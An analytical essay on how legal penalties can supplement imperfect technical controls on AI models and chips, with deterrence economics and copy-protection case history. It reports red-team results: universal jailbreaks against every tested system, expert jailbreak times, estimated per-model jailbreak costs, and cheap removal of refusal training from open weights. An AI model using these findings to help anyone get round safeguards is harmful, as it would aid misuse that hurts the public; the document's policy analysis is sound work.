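# Combining imperfect technical controls with legal deterrence in AI safety regimes

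## Technical controls on AI models and chips, and where they fail

In AI policy, a technical control is a feature of a model, chip or service that blocks, hinders or records a forbidden use. For example, developers train chatbots to decline requests for help with weapons, and cloud companies monitor customer accounts for signs of abuse. Engineers have also proposed chips that would count their own calculations and stop at a limit. The law supplements these controls with contracts, licences, fines, prosecutions and lawsuits. Much of its effect comes from legal deterrence, in which the prospect of a penalty keeps people from trying.

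Legal deterrence can supplement technical controls, which miss some violations. The leak rate is the share of would-be violations that succeed despite the controls and laws in place. When a government or company has no better control available, penalties can deter people who could get past the existing one, though they don't repair it. How well this works depends largely on who those people are and whether anyone can find them. Whether it is enough also depends on how much harm one success does. A film studio can tolerate some pirated copies, but it is much less clear that anyone can tolerate some engineered pathogens.

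Technical controls can block an act, make it harder, or leave evidence of it, and the law has a different use in each case. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure cannot supply it on request, and where blocking works there is nothing left to punish. Many more controls only make the act harder. A filter that takes a specialist seven hours to defeat will probably still stop someone who would give up after ten minutes, so the law has fewer and more determined people to deal with. Other controls only leave evidence, such as a log of an account's requests, without which a prosecutor may have no defendant. The same control can serve more than one of these functions, for example by blocking a novice but only slowing an expert.

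### Controls on models

Most people use a powerful model through an account, and the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can intervene at several points. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever they classify as harmful. These controls constrain only users, since the developer can retrain the model or run it without the filters. Users can sometimes get around them with a jailbreak, which is any technique that gets a safeguarded model to produce a forbidden answer. Some customers also pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that this kind of access may open weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

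In account monitoring, the developer checks the traffic on its service for signs of malicious use and bans the accounts responsible. This model control leaves the most evidence, and it constrains anyone who needs the service. However, a banned user can return under another name or spread a project over many false identities so that no single account looks suspicious. Monitoring also reduces other customers' privacy, because a company that inspects each query learns a lot about their business.

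All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, and whoever does so becomes the host and can leave the filters off. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques remove it cheaply, and that the developer cannot patch a weakness in copies it no longer runs.

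Developers of open-weight models therefore have an interest in removing dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model learns less of it. Every copy of the weights will have the same gap in knowledge, which in principle limits every later user. But the developer can still train a fuller version on the discarded data, and a downloader who has similar material can try to teach it to the model by fine-tuning. The institute found early evidence that removing harmful sources can keep dangerous abilities out while leaving harmless ones intact, but thought it unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

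Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty controls on models in use and distinguishes four kinds of adversary: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds tools around it. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that a major provider already has in production, but this finding assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low or moderate skill. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the enforcement controls inside the model, though those on the surrounding platform can persist. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, with a second rater checking seven of them, but the pattern follows from the engineering, because a control is weak against whoever operates the machine it runs on.

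### Controls on chips

Chips look easier to control than software. A large training run needs a large number of them in one place, where they draw enough power to be noticed, and few firms can make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty controls based on these facts and sorts them into monitoring, verification (showing that a claim of compliance is true) and enforcement.

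The main restriction on AI chips today is itself a legal rule, the United States' limit on exporting them to China. The rule relies on someone being able to check what buyers do with the chips after the sale, detect diversion (the movement of legally sold goods to a forbidden destination or user), and stop barred customers from renting equivalent computing power online. Ansari points out that export controls provide none of these abilities themselves.

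Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used and for how long, along with power draw and network traffic, for billing. Software trained on such data has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing. Know-your-customer checks, which require sellers to establish who their customers are and who owns them, link these records to a named customer. However, if one company turns a customer away, that customer can divide the work among several others, perhaps in several countries, and a firm with chips in its own building does not appear in cloud records.

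Controls on chips in private hands have to be in the chip itself, or at least travel with it. Designs include meters that halt a chip after a set amount of computation and methods of checking its location. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the company built those counters for debugging, and the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest of the metering options against a determined adversary. Leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop purpose-built meters, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and the meters would take about four more years to spread widely enough to matter.

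A chip's owner also has physical possession of it and plenty of time to tamper with it. Ansari therefore argues that the standard should be tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Tamper-evident designs don't prevent interference but leave a sign of it, an approach modeled on international nuclear inspections. Because such a control doesn't block violations, someone has to inspect the chips and someone has to be able to punish any violations found.

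### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

Much of the public evidence on model safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. By the end of 2025, its staff, acting as attackers, had found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests) for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

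The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on two leading AI systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke both, but needed ten minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, roughly forty times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Biology is the best-defended subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Differences in general capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well systems resisted attack, so the problem does not fade as models improve. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work developers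 put into their defences.

Safeguards against cyberattacks had the same problem in 2026. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this took them six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

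FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, has put prices on the differences between companies. Its testers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker using their toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results as they stood in July:

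| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found below about $14,000 |

These prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise produced about ten times as many working jailbreaks. The price differences between models matter more than any single price because someone Claude refuses can try Grok next. The strongest safeguard therefore protects the public only to the extent that less protected models lack the same dangerous abilities.

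These numbers measure how much effort an attack takes a skilled tester, not the leak rate, which is the share of real attempts that succeed. That share would also depend on how many people try, how skilled they are and when they give up. Even when a model complies, it may not cause harm, because its answer may be wrong or useless to a beginner. The tests do show that a capable and patient person can get through, and that some models require little patience.

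Open-weight models present the harder case, and two releases by the Chinese company Moonshot show why. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the company's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The safeguards did not keep the model from attempting offensive cyber operations, as TechInformed reported. Its limited skill did more to contain it. On a set of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never got as far as running code of its own choosing, whereas the most capable comparison models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average. (The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, something an ordinary user cannot do.)

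Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far more skilled model, followed in October with a different kind of control. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The older K3 had solved 33.3%. The removal therefore eliminated about a tenth of the tasks the model could otherwise solve, and the released version still solved well over twice as many as its predecessor. One likely reason the removal didn't have more effect is that finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing it, and K3.1 Pro is very good at programming.

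Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and the cuts achieved that. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, and the cuts kept K3.1 Pro below that score, which it would otherwise have exceeded. However, they did little to keep hacking skills from the public.

Open releases also limit how long controls on hosted models remain useful. In a later comparison of cyber abilities, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. A good safeguard on the best hosted model therefore gives defenders some months to prepare, which is roughly the institute's argument for safeguards.

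### The legal instruments

Where these controls fail, six main legal instruments can apply. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, such as the terms a user accepts when opening an account. A licence is permission, usually with conditions, to do something otherwise forbidden, and either a copyright owner or a government can grant one. A civil fine is a sum that an agency or court makes a violator pay without a criminal conviction. In a criminal prosecution, the state charges a person or company with an offence, and a conviction can lead to prison. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the people it harmed.

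Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best testing bodies, but the country has no statute on the safety of the most capable models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, observes that the Institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release, or action when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants measures including criminal penalties for misusing models and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also concedes that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction.

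Individual users can be just as hard to reach. Moonshot can inspect and close the account of anyone who plans an attack through its own service, but it receives nothing from someone who runs the downloaded weights of K3.1 Pro on a private machine. An investigator would have to start with the damage and trace it back to them.

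## How penalties add to an imperfect control

Gary Becker published the standard economic model of deterrence in 1968, and a 1974 collection reprinted it as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). It predicts that a person will break the law when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring in elsewhere. The model explains crime by differences in what people stand to gain and lose, without assuming that criminals have unusual motives. Offences should therefore fall when conviction becomes more likely, punishment becomes heavier, or legal work becomes better paid.

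Becker counts private protection, such as burglar alarms, among the costs of crime but leaves it out of the basic model. A technical control is protection of this kind. Adding one to the model means also specifying how often the control works and how much an attack costs the attacker.

### The break-even probability

Consider a single attempt at something forbidden, such as tricking a chatbot into giving weapons advice or shipping a chip to a barred buyer. Success is worth G to the person who tries. The control stops the attempt with probability b, and attacking it costs c in money, time and skill. The authorities punish the attempt with probability q, whether or not it succeeds, and the sanction (whatever a punished violator loses) costs F. The attempt pays when

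(1 − b)G − c > qF

The left side is the expected gain after allowing for the control, and the right side is the expected penalty. Dividing by F gives the break-even probability, which is the chance of punishment above which a violation no longer pays:

break-even probability = ((1 − b)G − c) / F

Suppose someone values success at 10 and would lose 20 if punished. With no control, a violation is worthwhile to them unless the chance of punishment is at least 50%. A control that stops half of all attempts and costs 1 to attack lowers this threshold to 20%, so the authorities can deter this person while catching fewer violators.

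For someone who values success at 100, the same control and penalty give a break-even probability of 245%. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so better policing alone cannot deter this person.

### A worked population

Would-be violators differ in how much they want to succeed. Suppose their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with b = 0.5, c = 1, q = 0.1 and F = 20. The expected penalty, qF, is then 2.

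| Measures in place | Who tries | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Law alone | Those who gain more than 2 (80%) | 80% |
| Control alone | Those who gain more than 2 (80%) | 40% |
| Law and control | Those who gain more than 6 (40%) | 20% |
| Law and control, but the violators are out of reach (F = 0) | Those who gain more than 2 (80%) | 40% |

The combination leaves less than 32%, the figure (80% of 40%) that would result if the law always deterred the same fifth of the people who would otherwise try. The control halves what an attempt is worth, so the same penalty deters many more people. Without the control, an expected penalty of 2 deters only those who gain less than 2. With it, the penalty also deters everyone who gains between 2 and 6, which is half of those who would have tried.

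In this example, the law lowers the leak rate by 20 percentage points with or without the control, from 40% to 20% with it and from 100% to 80% without it. The reduction is the same in both cases because the gains are evenly spread. If the gains ran from 10 to 20 instead, everyone would try despite both measures, and the law would add nothing to the control, because penalties deter people who are already close to giving up.

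The last row of the table is for an actor whom no court can punish, such as a foreign intelligence service. For this actor, legal penalties add nothing to the control. Most populations include both people the law can punish and people it can't. If a quarter of would-be violators are beyond the law's reach, the overall leak rate is 25%, and that quarter accounts for 40% of the successful violations. As enforcement improves, a growing share of the remaining violations comes from people it cannot affect.

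The example also gives everyone only one attempt, while a jailbreaker can usually try again. If people can retry until they succeed, the control alone leaves a leak rate of 80%, because it delays those who think success worth the effort without stopping them. Adding the law brings the rate down to 40%, since each new attempt carries another risk of punishment. (This assumes that punishment does not itself end the attempts, as a prison sentence might.)

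The formula also assumes that people are risk-neutral, so that a 10% chance of losing 20 weighs the same as a certain loss of 2. Cautious people would give up sooner, and people who enjoy risk would carry on for longer. It further assumes that violators keep their gains after punishment. If the authorities confiscate those gains, the leak rate under both measures falls only from 20% to about 17%, because punishment is rare in this example.

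In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) drop the assumption about gains. They model a company that uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to compete with the original developer. The more text the company copies, the more likely the regulator is to catch it, and if caught, it pays a penalty and has to leave the market. Sen and colleagues prove that if detection is reliable enough, some finite penalty always deters copying completely.

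A finite penalty can still be very large. In the case analyzed in most detail, the penalty needed to eliminate copying is at least the revenue from selling to the whole market at the original developer's price, divided by the chance of detecting a single copied token (a word or fragment of a word). If that chance were one in a million, the penalty would have to be at least a million times the revenue. A smaller penalty can limit the amount of copying without eliminating it. Complete deterrence also harms users because the original developer can charge monopoly prices once the competitor has gone.

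### One disaster or many small losses

Some harms, such as those from film piracy, accumulate, so halving the leak rate roughly halves the loss. Becker's analysis suits these harms well. It weighs the damage from offences against the cost of catching and punishing offenders, and the best number of offences is usually above zero.

With other harms, one success is enough for disaster. Suppose three people independently want to release an engineered pathogen, and each has a 20% chance of trying and succeeding. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of at least one release. Without the law, each person's chance would be 40%, and the chance of at least one release would be 78%. The law therefore halves each person's chance but reduces the overall risk by little more than a third. With ten such people, the risk is 89% even with both the technical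 control and the law in place. To keep the risk from three people below 5%, each one's chance would have to be under 2%.

These figures hold only if the three act independently. Attackers who use the same jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, which makes at least one success less likely for a given leak rate. However, sharing a jailbreak also makes attacks easier for everyone, which raises the leak rate.

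The same distinction matters for Scher's (2026) forecast in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which examines how governments could check compliance with an international halt on such research. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If the danger grows with total effort, the cut would reduce it greatly. It would be much less reassuring if one covert project could cause the disaster, because the people most willing to break the ban would make up most of the remaining effort. Some of them would also be hard to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with the computing power of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, too few for any known method to detect reliably.

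### How controls and laws strengthen each other

So far the chance of punishment has been a fixed number, but a control can raise it. To punish a violator, someone has to notice the violation, identify the person, bring a case and win it. If each step succeeds half the time, the chance of punishment is about 6%. Account logs help with the first two steps, and tamper-evident chips can do the same for hardware.

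Circumvention can also help prove intent. A customer who received a forbidden answer to an ordinary question can plausibly plead ignorance, but this is much harder for someone who spent seven hours disguising the request. A control that fails therefore still has some legal value, provided it leaves a record.

Suppose better records double the chance of punishment from 10% to 20% for the population in the worked example. With the law alone, the leak rate falls from 80% to 60%. With the control as well, it falls from 20% to zero, because even the most motivated person no longer expects to gain. Real populations will not produce such a clean result, but an extra unit of enforcement removes a larger share of the remaining leaks when the control has already made violations less attractive.

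The law can strengthen the control in return. Many people who could not defeat a safeguard themselves could do so with a tool that someone else had made. A ban on selling such tools keeps them off the open market, so more attempts fail and each one costs more. If this raised b from 0.5 to 0.6, the leak rate with both measures would fall from 20% to 10%. Such a ban also lets the authorities go after a few sellers instead of many users.

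Governments can also penalize the company responsible for the control. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells other firms access to its AI. Those firms want the AI to be safer because they bear some of the costs when it fails. Audits and fines raise the developer's investment in safety without using public money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

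Better security may also leave attackers with a reason to continue. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which a defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, and an attacker then responds. In one case, the defender's best choice is to invest in both finding and repairing. This cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.5 to about 0.2 units per opportunity, but a third of attacks still succeed, and attacking remains worthwhile for the attacker. Further spending would not benefit the defender enough to justify its cost. An expected penalty could deter that attacker if anyone were able to impose one.

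### When the law replaces the control

A company may instead treat legal protection as a reason to spend less on safeguards. Suppose it considers a 40% leak rate acceptable. Before the law, achieving that rate required a control that stopped half of all attempts. Once penalties deter some violators, a control that stops 30% of attempts achieves the same rate, so the company saves money and the public gets no benefit from the law.

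For actors the law can't reach, the result is worse than having no law. They face the weaker control and no penalty, so their leak rate rises from 40% to 60%. If the company lets the control weaken further, until it stops only 20% of attempts, the leak rate among people who fear punishment reaches 50%, which is also worse than the 40% under the original control with no law.

Firms are most likely to make this trade when they don't bear the harm themselves. A film studio loses sales when copy protection fails, but much of the damage from a misused model falls on strangers. A government that wants penalties to add to the protection a control provides may therefore have to set a minimum standard for the control as well as punish those who defeat it. Substitution can also run the other way, if a government cuts its enforcement budget because a safeguard looks impressive.

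### Certainty and severity

A risk-neutral offender in Becker's model cares only about the expected penalty. A 1% chance of losing 200 deters as well as a 10% chance of losing 20 and requires far fewer investigators. The cheapest policy would therefore be to catch very few offenders and punish them heavily. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

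Research on crime gives that policy little support. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) concludes that police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a literature review by economists, also finds far more evidence that crime responds to police than to the severity of punishment. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

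In *Deterrence*, a later review with the same title, Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. One concerns California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. The group facing the longer sentence had arrest rates about 20% lower, but imprisoning people for so long probably cost far more than the benefit was worth.

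Three of the other studies found no deterrent effect:

- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases and sought much longer sentences. Raphael and Ludwig compared the city's gun homicides with those of similar cities, and its adult homicide arrests with those of juveniles.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, the age at which people in Florida move from juvenile to adult courts. The drop was very small and statistically insignificant.
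- Hjalmarsson found that young men put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age of majority. There was no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

The fifth study was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. The threat was credible and close, but certainty does little unless the consequence is also unpleasant.

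The evidence on policing is more consistent. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with the others. Seven of nine evaluations of similar schemes found significant reductions in crime, with no sign that much of it had moved to nearby areas.

Nagin concluded from these results that the chance of being caught deters crime, which is a narrower claim than "certainty deters". Almost all the evidence concerns that chance, and it doesn't establish that more certain imprisonment after arrest would deter anyone. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence persuades people not to attempt a crime. A patrolling officer resembles a technical control at least as much as a penalty, so this research supports visible monitoring more directly than it supports prosecutions.

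It is uncertain how far the evidence on prison sentences applies to companies. Severity may matter more for them, partly because the studies mostly examined adding years to sentences that were already long. Nagin interprets the results as evidence of diminishing returns, so the first increments of punishment could still have a real effect. Someone who misuses a model today may risk only a closed account, so a serious fine would be a large change. Companies also employ lawyers to assess their legal exposure, so they are probably closer to Becker's calculating offender than a teenage car thief is.

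In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) apply such a calculation to India's data protection law. In their example, a company faces a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and other losses of 1 billion, while compliance costs roughly 100 million. The company complies if the chance that a breach occurs and is detected is above 2.9%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

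Darapaneni and colleagues also calculate how likely audits are to find a fault. An auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots a fault in an examined control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of finding any given fault. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to about 69%. Software that examined all 20 controls with the same accuracy would have an 80% chance in one audit, which is a good argument for automating the checks.

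Other findings apply less well to AI. When German forces arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less, since fraud depends less on whether police are on the street. Most AI violations are more like fraud than robbery. The finding that crime did not move elsewhere also applies poorly to online services, where a user blocked by one company can open an account with another in minutes.

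We can learn very little from studies of street crime about how penalties deter states. A government that runs a secret project does not expect a foreign court to imprison its officials, and it can hide evidence that a private company would have to surrender. It may still fear exposure, retaliation or the loss of trade, but nobody has measured those effects with anything like the randomised trials used to study police patrols.

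### The judgment-proof problem

Heavier fines also have a limit because a violator cannot pay more than they own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and become liable for $100,000. They have no more financial reason to be careful than if they were liable for only $30,000. A violator is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the penalty a court could impose, or if the penalty cannot reach them.

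If everyone in the worked population faces a fine of 20 but owns only 5, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 0.5, and the leak rate with both measures rises from 20% to 35%. Increasing the fine to 200 would change nothing. Doubling the chance of punishment would lower the rate, but only to 30%. Low assets therefore rule out Becker's cheap combination of rare and heavy fines. A legal cap on fines, such as the one in American export-control law, can similarly limit the penalty for rich violators.

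Large companies can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it should not build, and then spend too little on running it safely.

The liability rule affects how much an injurer's limited assets weaken deterrence. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any accident they cause. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take proper care. Suppose an accident would do $100,000 of damage, and a $2,500 precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability, an injurer with only $30,000 will skip it, because it reduces their expected payments by only $1,500.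 Under negligence, the same injurer will take it, because it removes their liability and saves them $3,000 in expected payments. An injurer with few enough assets would skip it under either rule.

Insurance could cover the difference, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets before anyone takes up a dangerous activity. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out poorer parties whose activities would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance works best when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because otherwise customers have less reason to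 be careful than they would without insurance.

Prison can punish people who have no money, but it costs the public far more than collecting a fine, and the authorities need to have the offender in custody. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for separating defendants who cannot pay from those nobody can find, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. In the deterrence formula, poverty limits F and anonymity reduces q. Compulsory insurance may help with a small company that has a registered address and an empty bank account, but not with an anonymous user running a downloaded model, however rich that user is.

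## Copy protection backed by contracts and a ban on circumvention

Digital rights management (DRM) is the use of technical controls to limit what customers can do with the films, music, games or books they buy. It is the longest trial so far of imperfect controls backed by law. Film studios have sold encrypted DVDs since 1997, and the United States banned circumvention (defeating or avoiding a technical control) in 1998. Outsiders have since broken the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and someone has published the master key to the system that protects the signal between a player and a screen. All three systems still have licensing bodies, and a court enforced the DVD licence more than a decade after the DVD encryption was broken.

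### How a key becomes a contract

Studios encrypt films before pressing them on discs, and a player can't show them without the right keys. A company that wants to sell DVD players has to get those keys from the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the Content Scramble System (CSS). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), found that the association charged no royalties, only an administrative fee of about $9,200 for each category of product. Hundreds of manufacturers had taken licences. The studios mainly wanted manufacturers to make promises about how their players would work.

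Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules* for PlayReady, a newer system, divide these promises in the usual way. Compliance rules set out what a product may do with a film, such as where it may send the picture, and robustness rules set out how well it must protect its keys and other sensitive parts. The DVD rules ran to 48 pages and mostly listed things that players must not do, according to *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications* (2004), a commentary from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

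American law does not impose most of these rules. Apart from a special provision for video recorders, manufacturers may ignore any particular copy-protection signal. The keys give the studios their leverage, because a manufacturer that refuses the contract cannot lawfully build a working player.

The DVD Copy Control Association's *CSS License Agreement* with InterVideo, a Californian software company, allowed InterVideo to reveal the CSS keys only to named employees and barred it from copying the documents that contained them. InterVideo also agreed not to reverse engineer the system, except for limited testing of its own products. Its duty to protect the most sensitive secrets lasts until at least three years after anyone last uses CSS commercially, or until the last copyright in a CSS-encrypted film expires, whichever is later.

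The penalties are more cautious than the duties:

- A serious breach of secrecy costs a fixed sum, which spares the association from having to prove its losses. Related events count as one breach, and a court can reduce the sum if the company reported the problem promptly.
- The contract caps a manufacturer's total liability, and the cap can fall if its products earned little.
- Both sides agree in advance that some breaches do harm that money cannot repair, which makes it easier to get an injunction. The association can sometimes suspend a licence while a court considers the case.
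- Film studios can sue a manufacturer themselves. They can get an injunction and recover some costs, but not damages.

A manufacturer therefore risks losing its licence to sell players as well as having to make a limited payment. Losing the licence may be the heavier penalty for a company with a product line to protect. The reduction for prompt reporting also gives the manufacturer a reason to reveal a leak it might otherwise hide.

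Licensors can also cancel, or revoke, keys. HDCP, the system for cables between players and screens, gives each set of device keys an identifying number. Under Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), the licensor can send film distributors a list of revoked numbers to distribute with new films. Equipment that receives the list can then reject devices that use those keys. The agreement does not specify how a product must respond, but it warns that licences for other technologies in the same product may.

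### The ban on circumvention and on tools

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 extends legal deterrence to everyone else in the United States. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained that Congress feared digital copying would overwhelm ordinary copyright enforcement and therefore tried to stop pirates before they made a copy.

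Section 1201 of the Act bans circumventing a control on access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making, importing, offering or supplying tools whose main purpose is to circumvent controls on either access or copying. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17*, a person who circumvents a control on copying does not break section 1201, although any copies made may infringe copyright.

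Sections 1203 and 1204, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, set the penalties. An injured company can claim either its actual losses and the violator's profits or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, device or offer. A court can triple the award if the same person offends again within three years. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and both figures double for later ones.

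These amounts deter commercial sellers much better than home users. A company that sells 100,000 illegal devices faces at least $20 million in statutory damages if the court counts each device separately. Someone who copies a $20 film at home with a free tool would owe between $200 and $2,500 for the circumvention, so the break-even probability of having to pay is between 0.8% and 10%. But nobody monitors what people copy at home, so the real chance is probably far lower. A hobbyist who gives a tool away may also escape the criminal penalties, which require a financial motive.

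### DeCSS and the lawsuits

In September 1999 a 15-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two people he knew only online produced DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Hundreds of websites soon offered it. The film industry sent letters demanding that they remove it, and some sites complied. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine and had posted the program on the magazine's website. Two other defendants settled.

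The court quickly ordered Corley to take DeCSS down. He did, but he kept a list of links to other sites that offered it and urged readers to make more copies. By July the list had nearly 500 entries, so the order had not made DeCSS hard to find by the time the trial began.

Corley argued that a permanent injunction would be futile because the program was already widely available. The New York court admitted that this point troubled it, but gave two main answers. First, if wide distribution were a defence, anyone threatened with an injunction would have a reason to spread the program as widely as possible. Second, Corley's popular site could still supply people who did not yet have a copy, even if other sites also offered it. The court also hoped that the decision would warn others.

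Damages would not have worked well because the studios could hardly prove how many sales they had lost, and the court saw no clear way to count "offers" of a program available across the internet. The court granted the injunction and extended it to links, mainly because many of the linked sites might be abroad and beyond its reach. To protect free speech, it made people liable for linking only if they knew what they were linking to and meant to spread the program. The appeals court upheld the injunction in November 2001.

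Other cases over DeCSS went less well for the industry. The DVD Copy Control Association sued in California, claiming that the program revealed its trade secrets. In 2004 an appeals court there lifted a preliminary injunction because the secrets were probably public by then. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, and courts acquitted him twice in 2003. The ban on tools was more durable than trade-secret law because it did not depend on secrecy.

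Under the InterVideo version of the CSS contract, if someone other than the licensee made the secrets public, the strictest secrecy duties generally survived only if the association sued within 120 days and won an injunction within a year. The association therefore had a reason to sue quickly even when no lawsuit could recall the copies.

The contract worked best against established companies. In 2008 RealNetworks, which held a CSS licence, launched RealDVD, a program that saved DVDs to a computer. It sued first, in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* (2009), asking the court to declare that it had broken neither its licence nor the Act. The court halted sales shortly after the launch, and a settlement made the ban permanent in 2010. Kaleidescape, another licensee, sold home servers that stored films and played them without the disc. A California court found in 2012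 that this broke the licence, and the DVD Copy Control Association reported that an injunction would take effect in November 2014, fifteen years after DeCSS was released.

Free programs could copy DVDs throughout this period. Kaleidescape's servers probably contributed much less to piracy than DeCSS did, but Kaleidescape was an easier legal target because it had signed a contract, was based in California and had a business to lose. The law kept copying out of mainstream products, where it might have become an ordinary feature, and left it to people willing to find and install unofficial software.

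### AACS and HDCP after the leaks

Blu-ray discs use a later system called AACS, designed to recover from leaks. In early 2007 people published keys that unlocked films protected by it. The licensing body demanded their removal, but the demands made one key famous, as users of the news site Digg responded by reposting it until the site stopped deleting it.

Revocation worked better than the demands, though not for long. The licensing body cancelled the keys of affected software players, and their makers issued updates that customers had to install to watch new films. This put pressure on manufacturers without a lawsuit. But revocation could not protect discs already sold, and outsiders defeated the replacement keys within weeks.

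The law could still obstruct sellers of circumvention tools. In 2014 a federal court in New York ordered internet and payment companies to stop serving the Chinese maker of DVDFab, a program that copied Blu-ray discs. The company moved to other web addresses. Such an order can raise a foreign seller's costs by cutting it off from firms it needs to reach customers, even when the court cannot act against the seller directly.

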